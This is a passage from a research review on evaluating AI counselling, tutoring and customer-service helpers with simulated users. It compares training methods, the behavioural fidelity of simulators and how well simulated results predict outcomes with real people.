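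Each counsellor met the same 30 resistant clients, as well as cooperative clients of the *Patient-Ψ* type. DeepSeek-v3.2 played all the clients and judged the transcripts. On its version of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a checklist of a therapist's skills, the four general models averaged 8.5 with resistant clients and the 11 specialised models averaged 3.9. The general models scored an average of 0.9 points higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. The specialised models scored an average of 0.8 points lower with resistant clients, and ten of the 11 had lower scores.

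The specialised models' clients also argued with them more and rejected more of what they said. Qin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have taught these models to treat resistance as a cue for confrontation, so that they copied the more aggressive language in their training data and sometimes exaggerated it. A good therapist who confronts a client has usually judged that the relationship can bear it, but that judgement doesn't appear in the transcript. A model that copies the words could easily learn to confront clients who resist without learning when it is safe.

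The evidence for this explanation is weak. On average, clients explicitly resisted in 45% of turns with the specialised models and 32% with the general ones, but the two groups overlap a lot. Clients resisted in 43% of turns with DeepSeek-v3.2 and 52% with MiniMax-M2.5, both general models, but in only 23% with the specialised SoulChat2. Qin and colleagues also suggest that the specialised models' training included too few resistant clients, which fits poorly with the idea that the models learned to confront such clients from the same data. Researchers could investigate this by reading what the counsellors in the training data said after a client resisted.

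The base models may also be responsible. SoulChat2 is built on Qwen2-7B, a small model unlikely to match GPT-5.4, and the test did not include Qwen2-7B without the counselling training. The resistant and cooperative clients also came from different simulators, so the two conditions differed in more than resistance.

Qin and colleagues themselves blame the scoring for the general models' high marks. They found that with resistant clients these models turned to safe moves, such as explaining psychology and asking for information, and they argue that the judge model rewarded smooth avoidance. To measure how closely a counsellor responds to an uncooperative client, they designed a score of their own:

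$$I=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\log\dfrac{P(y_t\mid x_t)}{P(y_t)}}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=-\log_2 P(x_t)$$

In this formula, x_t is what the client says at turn t, and y_t is the counsellor's reply. The fraction inside the logarithm compares the probability of that reply, given what the client has just said, with its probability in general. A counsellor whose replies did not depend on what the client said would score zero. The weight w_t makes surprising client turns count for more, so a turn with a probability of 1 in 16 counts four times as much as one with a probability of 1 in 2.

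With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 scored 1.15, the highest of all 19 counsellors, while the best version of the researchers' own system scored 0.79. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.4 used its responsiveness to defuse clients' resistance when it should have worked on that resistance. That may be right, but motivational interviewing teaches counsellors not to argue with a resistant client, and some of its practitioners might approve of what GPT-5.4 did.

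Four licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy rated 30 conversations from each of six counsellors. They gave the highest marks to a version of the researchers' system in which GPT-5.4 wrote the replies. But they didn't rate any of the four general models on their own, so it remains unclear whether the judge model overrated GPT-5.4.

### Imitation against preference training

When different kinds of training are compared on the same base model, model size can't explain differences in the results. Tahir (2025) made this comparison in *The Thinking Therapist* using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024. The helpers were meant to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, which aims to change how people relate to difficult thoughts and feelings, not to get rid of them. Another model, Mistral-Large, wrote 100 sessions, playing both therapist and patient. Tahir rated the sessions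 and kept the best 50, which contained 1,250 therapist replies.

Some variants of the helper learned from these replies by plain imitation. Others learned by odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which pairs each good reply, y⁺, with a worse reply to the same message, y⁻. In its standard form, ORPO minimizes

$$L=-\log P(y^+)\;-\;\lambda\,\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^+)+\text{odds}(y^-)},\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

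where P is the probability that the model gives to a reply, adjusted for length. The part before the minus sign in the middle is ordinary imitation of the good reply. The rest shrinks as the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one, and λ sets how much this comparison counts. A helper trained with ORPO therefore still imitates, but it also gets examples of what not to say.

Tahir trained two versions of each kind of helper, one that wrote out its reasoning before replying and one that didn't, and tested the untrained base model both ways too. Each of the six variants held 150 sessions of 25 turns with the same 150 simulated patients, played by GPT-5 mini. A version of Mistral-Large fine-tuned on human-rated transcripts scored how faithfully the helper delivered the therapy and how much empathy it showed.

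| Training | Writes out reasoning | Fidelity to the therapy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 26.3 | 5.45 |
| None | Yes | 26.9 | 5.29 |
| Imitation | No | 22.1 | 4.72 |
| Imitation | Yes | 24.8 | 5.07 |
| Preference (ORPO) | No | 29.5 | 5.76 |
| Preference (ORPO) | Yes | 29.6 | 5.68 |

Training the helper by imitation made it worse than the untrained model. All six variants share the same base model, so the base model can't be the cause of the difference. Scoring bias is also an unlikely cause, because it would probably have favoured the imitators over the untrained model. Tahir had picked the imitators' training sessions for their high ratings on the same two scales, and the judge was a version of the model that wrote those sessions.

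It is less clear whether unfamiliar clients contributed to the gap. Tahir generated the test patients the same way as the patients in the training sessions. In an exploratory analysis, a helper's relative performance changed significantly for only one type of patient, and that helper was untrained. Self-induced shift may have affected the imitators over 25 turns, but the judge rated whole transcripts, so the scores can't show whether the sessions got worse as they went on. Tahir suspects that the imitators learned the surface content of the replies because they had so few examples, and expects more varied data to narrow the gap. The makers of Ash, who had far more transcripts, might not see the same effect.

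ORPO, the preference training method in this experiment, compares two replies to the same message, and its formula does not depend on how the patient feels afterwards. The experiment therefore suggests that a developer can improve on plain imitation without rewarding a helper for its effect on the client.

### Copying the therapist's reasoning

A helper trained only on a therapist's words must infer why the therapist chose them. Training it on the therapist's reasoning as well might help when a client behaves unexpectedly. In Tahir's experiment, written reasoning raised the imitators' fidelity score by 2.7 points overall and by 3.5 points with argumentative or resistant patients, although the second figure comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis.

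Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *ODRA*, got the opposite result with resistant patients. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write 150 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, including the therapist's reasoning at each turn about whether the patient was interfering with the therapy, how resistant the patient seemed, and what to do next. They also produced a second set of sessions with the patients' resistance mechanism switched off. They then fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-9B on each set, with and without the reasoning, to make four helpers. Using 150 new patient profiles, they tested the first set's two helpers on resistant patients and the second set's two on cooperative ones. GPT-4o scored the helpers on six therapy skills, each from 0 to 6.

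The two helpers tested with cooperative patients both averaged about 5.5, whether or not they were trained with the reasoning. Of the two tested with resistant patients, the one trained without the reasoning averaged 4.6 and the one trained with it averaged 4.1, and the largest losses were in strategy and collaboration. Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues think 150 sessions were too few for a helper to learn the reasoning. They add that training on it ties a helper more firmly to a set procedure, so a patient who interrupts the procedure disrupts the helper more.

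The judge's preference for longer replies could also explain some or all of the gap in scores. Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues acknowledge that judges like GPT-4o favour longer replies, and with resistant patients the helper trained on reasoning wrote about 51 words per reply while the other wrote about 101. The two helpers that met cooperative patients both wrote about 50 words per reply and had almost the same scores. Repeating the test with replies of equal length would show how much of the gap is due to length.

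In the same study, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the sessions without the resistance mechanism, so resistant patients were unfamiliar to it. This helper averaged 5.3 with cooperative patients and 4.1 with resistant ones. Training on sessions with resistant patients raised the latter score by only 0.1, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains little of the drop.

When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the sessions, its therapist also scored about 1.2 points lower with resistant patients than with cooperative ones on four of the six skills (guided discovery, focus, strategy and understanding). The Llama helper that copied its cooperative sessions lost about the same amount. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder patients and from a rating scale that rewards progress through the therapy, which resistant patients obstruct. A developer who sees a helper's score fall with difficult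 clients should find out how far a skilled human therapist's score would fall with the same clients.

Imitation does seem to be at fault in a conversation that Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues reproduce from another helper, a Llama-3-8B model they had fine-tuned on MIRROR. MIRROR is a collection of short sessions built around one technique, helping the patient see a negative thought differently. A patient who was terrified of gaining weight told this helper that she couldn't stop weighing herself. It suggested that she treat changes in her weight as part of her journey. When she replied that the changes were the failure, it suggested they were opportunities to learn. She said this was only a nicer way of telling her she had messed up again.

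The helper kept offering gentle versions of an idea that she had already rejected. MIRROR includes resistant patients, so this helper had examples of resistance to learn from, but it had little besides reframing to offer. GPT-4o still gave it the third-highest average score of the six Llama helpers tested with resistant patients, which suggests that a judge scoring general skills may not notice when a helper is stuck.

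### What people checked

No helper talked to a real client in the studies by Qin, Tahir, Rodriguez-Juan, Deng and their colleagues. Steenstra and colleagues do not list a test with real clients among their main contributions either. The nine people in their evaluation, including AI engineers, clinicians and policy experts, assessed a dashboard for exploring the results.

Professionals checked some of the material. Besides the practitioners who rated counsellors for Qin and colleagues, four experts in cognitive behavioural therapy rated the simulated clients and mostly found their resistance plausible, though a comparison with real clients would be stronger evidence. Three licensed psychologists ranked the *ODRA* sessions above those from two other collections, but they did not rate the helpers trained on those sessions. The finding that reasoning made a helper worse with resistant patients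 therefore rests on GPT-4o's judgments alone.

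## How closely do simulated clients behave like real ones?

A test on simulated clients is informative only if they act much as real people would in the same situation, a property called behavioural fidelity. Measuring it requires comparing the simulated clients with real people in that situation. Privacy and ethics make this difficult in therapy, so the largest direct comparison comes from customer service.

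### Customers of a shop and an airline

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated customers on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. In a typical task, a customer wants to return an air purifier or add bags to a flight. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in chats with an AI agent, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

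The comparison covered four dimensions of behaviour. Communication style includes politeness and message length. Information pattern is how much customers reveal and how early. Clarification covers their questions, doubts and expressions of certainty. Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. A program measured these by searching the customers' messages for words and patterns, such as "please" or "not sure".

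For each measure, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's figure, M, with the figure for people, H, using the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

If 10% of people's turns are polite and 30% of the simulator's are, the score is 2 × 10 / (10 + 30) × 100, or 50. Equal figures give 100. Applied to some of the rates in the study, the formula gives these scores:

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator | Dice |
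|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 48 |
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 7 |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, emails and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM) | 70 |
| Clarification | Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 67 |
| Error reaction | Turns that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 61 |

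Two tasks illustrate these differences. In one, the agent asked a customer for his name and ZIP code. The person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences and added that it had no order number. In the other, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person typed "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add the bags to that booking anyway.

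The User-Sim Index is a score from 0 to 100 that averages the four behaviour scores with two others. One measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The other is based on calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and with real users. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The gap is slightly larger on the four behaviour scores alone, which average about 73 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 92 for people. It is widest in communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45 and people scored 87.

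Stronger models were not reliably better simulators. A higher rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, tended to go with a higher index only among OpenAI's GPT models. Special training did not guarantee a good simulator either. UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained to write users' messages, scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A newer version, UserLM-2.0, is less wordy, but *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that people still conveyed each part of a task in 34 words, 40% fewer than any simulator.

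Prompting a simulator to correct its unrealistic behavior can improve some behaviors but make others less realistic. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its share of uncertain turns rose from 7%, about the human rate, to 13%, and it expressed emotion less often. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

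*AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search system wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Changing the prompt altered such averages, but a program trained to tell simulated sessions from real ones would still correctly identify which was which in a pair at least 85% of the time.

The study used shopping and airline tasks rather than care. Its participants were American crowd workers who were following an instruction and had no real product to return, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. The gap could be larger in therapy, because a client has more to hide than a shopper. It could also be smaller, because developers of simulated clients put far more work into portraying secrecy and hesitation than went into τ-bench's short task descriptions.

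### Pushing back at the right moment

A simulated client could match people's average behaviour and still react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this with real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Huang picked out moments when ChatGPT had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, had a simulator write the user's next message, and compared it with the one the user actually sent.

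Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of the AI's challenges and 8.2% of its endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, which plays most of the users in *PersonaChatBench*, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Luna's replies depended more on whether the AI was right than on whether it had challenged or endorsed the user. Luna disputed 49% of the challenges that a judge model considered mistaken and 21% of those it considered correct, compared with 24% and 19% for real users.

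In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the AI agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

This would be a serious fault in a simulated therapy client, because many clients hold false beliefs, such as that they are beyond help. If a helper endorses a real client's delusion, the client may well become more convinced of it. A simulated client that corrects its own delusion would end the exchange before the helper did much damage, so the helper would look safer than it is. Nobody has shown that simulated therapy clients correct their own delusions, and their prompts describe their beliefs in much more detail than Huang's prompt did.

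The result also depends on the simulator and on what counts as pushing back. Like real users, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more often after challenges (43%) than after endorsements (24%), but both rates were at least twice those of real users. Luna often answered a challenge by restating its request ("I meant ..."). If all such replies count as pushback, the difference between Luna and real users in sensitivity to challenges disappears. A language model classified about half of 40 such replies as insisting on the original request in different words. Counting only that share as pushback would leave a gap of 5 to 8 percentage points instead of 12.

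### Students who make the wrong mistakes

Researchers can compare simulated students with records of real conversations. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 2,000 online chats from the learning platform Eedi, in which trained tutors helped middle-school students with maths problems. At each student turn, they gave a simulator the conversation so far, had it write the student's next message, and compared it with the real one. Some simulators were large models given a prompt, mainly GPT-4.1, and others were small Llama models fine-tuned on the real chats.

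| How often the simulated message matched the real one | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of move, such as giving an answer or asking for information | 50–58% | 66–68% |
| Right or wrong, as the real answer was | 59–60% | 56–58% |
| Same error, when the real student made one | 1–3% | 5–8% |

The prompted students did slightly better on correctness because they mostly gave right answers, as the real students did. A simulated student who was always right would match all of the real students' correct answers but none of their mistakes. The tendency to answer correctly is hard to remove with instructions. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that strong models without guidance outperformed the average student in every grade. Asking them to perform at a particular grade level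 changed their results, but no combination of model and prompt matched average students across subjects and grades.

The low scores on errors matter most for testing a tutor. A student who multiplies where she should divide needs different help from one who misread the question, and a good tutor works out which mistake the student made. Even when Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a summary of the whole conversation, including the student's mistakes, the model reproduced the actual error only 19% of the time.

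An exact match is a stricter standard than a test needs, since the same student might make a different mistake on another day. A simulator would be good enough if it produced the same mix of mistakes as a class of real students, but these scores don't measure that directly. The scores for type of move, however, are less impressive than they look. Three people with experience of teaching maths labelled 71% to 83% of the turns they checked by hand as attempts at an answer, so a simulator that only attempted answers could match most of those turns.

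Fine-tuning fixed much of what was unrealistic about how simulated students wrote. When a tutor invited one student to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", the fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and a prompted model named the answer it would enter. But fine-tuning made the messages too short. The best fine-tuned model averaged 2.3 words per message, compared with 4.1 for real students. The fine-tuned simulated students also sounded alike, whereas some real students wrote at length and others kept saying they couldn't do it.

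### Depressed clients who improve too fast

According to Sabour and colleagues, research keeps finding that simulated therapy clients open up too readily and resolve their main problem within one session. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) measured this for depression in *PSI-Bench*. They built simulated clients using the *Patient-Ψ* and *Roleplay-doh* methods, with seven language models for each, and compared them with clients in existing conversations about depression.

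A language model classified the client in each message as stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing a real change in feeling or understanding. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human clients were still stuck. Starting around the third turn, simulated clients quickly moved past this stage, and by the fourth their messages were turning from negative to positive. Their messages were also much longer, averaging between 64 and 319 words depending on the simulator, compared with 18 for the human clients.

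Human clients also differed more from one another. Some used a wide vocabulary and others repeated themselves, while nearly all the simulated clients had a similarly wide vocabulary. At any given turn, 30% to 50% of the human clients wrote something emotionally neutral, but simulated clients seldom did so after their first message. A helper tested on such clients would therefore encounter few neutral replies such as "I guess."

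As in customer service, larger models were not reliably better. The *Patient-Ψ* method with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models, scored highest for similarity to the human clients, at 61.8 out of 100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did better than the much larger gpt-oss-120b with both methods. Hoang and colleagues suggest that stronger models write clients who are too coherent and self-aware.

Two features of the comparison may affect the size of the gap. The human clients were actors or crowd workers, because records of real therapy are hard to obtain. The simulated clients talked to a language model playing the counsellor, and an eager counsellor might make any client feel better sooner. Hoang and colleagues found the same pattern when a second model played the counsellor, but they did not try human counsellors. They also did not test simulated clients with an explicit trust score, like those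 of Sabour and colleagues, which may improve more slowly.

In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026), human trainee counsellors held 64 text chats with fellow students playing clients and 74 with clients played by the model Mixtral 8x7B, based on the same case studies. A program classified every sentence. Clients played by students used 59% of their sentences to explore and clarify the problem, compared with 45% for the simulated clients. The simulated clients used more of their sentences to discuss solutions (18% compared with 11%) and to close the conversation (12% compared with 6%).

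The counsellors behaved differently too. With simulated clients, 36% of their sentences reflected back or clarified facts, compared with 26% with human clients, and 12% steered the conversation, compared with 23%. Some of that steering was about taking turns to write, which is probably unnecessary with a program that waits for each message. Even so, the differences suggest that a test with simulated clients may require different skills from a session with a person.

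Mixtral is an old model and may be an unusually poor actor. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten models played patients with respiratory complaints. Mixtral was the wordiest, averaging 89.7 words per reply against 12.9 for human role-players. It was much less wordy in the counselling chats, where messages from both sides averaged 29 words, against 25 in chats with human clients. Wordiness therefore can't explain all the differences between the chats with simulated clients and those with human ones. Differences between the trainees may explain some, because those who met simulated clients included students from another university.

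*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 76 real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, taken from public videos, with sessions in which a language model wrote both sides. It tracks the emotional tone of the words through each session. The ups and downs of real and artificial sessions barely matched, but neither did those of two real sessions. Real counsellors varied more in tone than artificial ones, while real and artificial clients differed less consistently in how much their tone varied. This is weak evidence about simulated clients, since a client in a ready-made script doesn't have to respond to a helper.

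### Simulators that pass for people

The best simulators do much better than these results suggest. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators read pairs of conversations based on the same user profile, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the human. They were right over 98% of the time when a general language model played the user. Their accuracy dropped to 61.8% when the simulator was a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate users, and to 49.5%, no better than chance, with the full TRACER training method. A fairly small model can therefore be trained to avoid the over-tidy style of general models.

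Simulated medical patients have also done well. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, had GPT-4o answer doctors' questions from transcripts of consultations in which resident doctors had played the patients. Two clinical educators judged 96.6% of its answers accurate and appropriate. Fifty psychology undergraduates then read a mixture of the original dialogues and GPT-4o's, and recognized only 42% of GPT-4o's as simulated.

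That figure is below chance because the students tended to assume that any patient was human. The simulated patients were still less convincing than the human ones, since the students judged 58% of them to be human, compared with 81% of the human patients. A short hint about formal language and missing "ums" raised the share of simulated patients they recognized as simulated from 32% to 52%.

Newer simulators also did well in the later comparison of ten models. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 13.2 words per reply, almost the same as the human role-players, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to them in what it said. No model was the most human-like on every measure.

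Both medical studies used the doctors' questions from the old transcripts, so a simulated patient's answers could not change the next question. The studies therefore tested whether a simulator can answer like a patient, but not whether it would behave like one with a helper who is rude or misses a hint.

A change that makes simulators' language more realistic may not do the same for their feedback on the AI's answers, which is a reason to distinguish between the two. When *UXBench Pro* (2026) added a retrieval step, in which simulators look up relevant material before writing, 11 of 12 models wrote more like real users. But only three of the ten models with complete results gave more realistic feedback.

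### What a rating of "realistic" measures

Developers often ask clinicians or teachers whether a simulated client seems realistic. This catches obvious failures, such as a client who talks like a therapist, but a client can seem realistic without being typical. If the sixteen-year-old admits to drinking the first time the helper asks, a clinician may find this believable, because some teenagers would. If every simulated teenager does the same, the group is unrealistic even though each transcript is believable.

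Ratings can also measure how well a model follows its script. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), six clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. One found them slightly realistic, four moderately realistic and one very realistic. Four of the six remarked on guarded or flat behaviour, which the model had been scripted to show. In *DiaCBT* (2025), three experts rated simulated clients as very accurate, but they were comparing the clients with their own written profiles, which may not be representative of real clients.

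Experts also disagree about which simulated clients seem real. Hoang and colleagues asked 20 mental-health professionals which of two simulated clients communicated more like a real patient. The majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time, which supports the benchmark, at least for simulators ranked far apart. But the professionals agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the opinion of one or two clinicians is weak evidence.

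Teachers gave simulated students high ratings even though they could describe how those students differed from real ones. *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova, Macina and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 2,861 conversations in which teachers tutored a sixth-grader played by GPT-3.5. The teachers had rated 79% of the conversations as typical of a student that age. Yet the simulated students wrote 68% of the words, compared with 12% to 34% for students in records of human teaching. The difference is large, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because some of those records came from whole classes or language lessons.

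When Martynova and colleagues interviewed 12 of the teachers, most said the simulated students were unusually attentive and showed little emotion. Their real students got frustrated or embarrassed when confused, and some went quiet. One teacher noted that no simulated student had ever said "Forget it. I can't do it." Others mentioned the simulated students' technical language, their lack of questions, and how they dropped their own solution as soon as the teacher disagreed. The teachers did recognize some behaviour from their classrooms, including getting stuck on one wrong method and contradicting themselves.

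The ratings were also correlated with how well the lesson had gone. Teachers cleared up the student's confusion in 83% of the conversations they called typical and in only 43% of the others. A developer who kept only the typical conversations would discard nearly half of those in which the student stayed confused, even though a tutoring system most needs to be tested on such students before release.

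## Do results with simulated clients predict results with real people?

Simulated clients that talk too much or recover too fast could still be useful if helpers that do well with them also do well with real people. A test's predictive validity is how well its results with simulated clients predict results with real ones.

A test on simulated clients might forecast three things about results with real people. Suppose a developer tries two AI therapists on simulated teenagers, and one misses signs of danger in 5% of conversations and the other in 10%. The developer might forecast the level of failure, expecting rates of about 5% and 10% with real teenagers. A more modest forecast is the ranking, that the first will be safer than the second. The developer might also forecast the kind of failure, for example that both will mostly go wrong by missing signs of danger. Any of these forecasts can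 hold while the others fail.

### Patients who ask a medical chatbot for advice

In medicine, tests with simulated patients have badly overestimated how well people do with a chatbot's help. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario might reasonably suspect.

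The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK, who had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each had help from a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also put the scenarios directly to the three models, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient, ten for each scenario with each model.

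| | Models alone | Simulated patients using the models | People using the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The results with simulated patients overestimated how well real people would do with a chatbot, by at least 26 percentage points for naming relevant conditions and at least 13 for choosing a course of action. Real people who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

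In the human conversations, information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. Only seven of those people supplied more symptoms later. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one of them said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

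People then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 39% were relevant, so people were hardly better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

Simulated patients could still have been informative if they had struggled with the same scenarios as people. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line to the two sets of scores for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions.

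The slopes for the course of action may understate how closely simulated patients matched people. In 26 of the 30 pairings of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly, whereas people's choices varied. If people scored 20% on the scenarios where simulated patients scored 0%, and 70% on those where they scored 100%, the same scenarios would be hard for both groups, but the slope would be only 0.5. For conditions, however, there was no relationship. The study can't show whether simulated patients rank helpers correctly, since people got similar results with all three models.

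The data come from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. A model that asked about the onset of a headache would avoid some of these failures, so 34.5% is a poor estimate of how well people do with a chatbot today. The participants were also acting from scripts, whereas someone who is really ill has more reason to be thorough, but may be frightened and has no written summary of the symptoms to consult. The simulated patients were also basic. GPT-4o had the whole scenario in its prompt and a short instruction to talk like a layperson. A simulated patient that revealed facts in stages might have predicted the human results better. A developer could test this because the scenarios and conversations are public.

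No published study seems to have repeated the whole comparison with newer models. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) still relied on Bean and colleagues for evidence about how the public fares. The closest later studies involve people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI* (2026), they talked to an agent built on Google's Gemini in a Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026, and 1,228 of them reported a diagnosis. The researchers scored the agent's list of possible diagnoses but not what its users concluded. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested another system in a primary care clinic.

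Training a simulator on real conversations can make it overestimate people's success less. In *ChatBench* (2025), people answered test questions with a chatbot's help. A simulator without special training greatly overestimated their success because it couldn't reproduce their mistakes. Fine-tuning it on conversations about 237 of the questions raised the correlation between its results and people's accuracy on 159 other questions by 22 to 26 points, but reduced the average error by only 21% to 26%.

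### Errors that cancel in the average

A simulation can get the average success rate nearly right while being wrong about most of the tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the retail tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test that Zhou and colleagues also used. GPT-4o was always the agent, and its success rate over 115 tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customers changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

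The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in 18 of the tasks. They had sorted these tasks into six levels of difficulty, according to how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with simulated customers. To compare the two sets of results, they calculated the calibration error:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl|\,s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\,\bigr|$$

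Here s_i is the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty i, and w_i is the share of the human conversations that involved those tasks. Suppose there are two difficulty levels, with 60% of conversations on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. With simulated customers, the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. With people, it succeeds on 70% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. The overall success rate is 62% in both cases, even though the rates differ by 20 points on easy tasks and 30 on hard ones. The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30, or 24 points.

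The real results followed a similar pattern. On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants, a difference of 4.8 points, but the calibration error was 15.1. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

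Some of that error probably comes from the method. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using five simulated runs, then compared those same runs with the human results. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the calculation will then treat the task as impossible. Even a perfect simulator would therefore have had some calibration error. Comparing the human results with a new set of simulated runs, done after the sorting, would have removed this problem.

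The size of the error also depended on who the customers were:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

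African American Vernacular English is a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. All its speakers in the study were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were white, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

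A developer who checked the simulation only against speakers of Standard American English would find almost identical average success rates, 50.0% against 50.6%. The other group's success rate was 11 points lower, which the simulation did not show. A developer testing a therapy helper for a new population faces the same risk, because the people available for checking the simulation are often the ones already in the records.

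Adding a background to the simulated customer's persona didn't reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

### Ranking tutors and writing assistants

The results are more encouraging when the developer only needs to know which helper is better. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants, about half on maths problems and half on writing a document such as an email or a blog post. Each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the same people in conversations with the same assistants, and a judge model rated those conversations.

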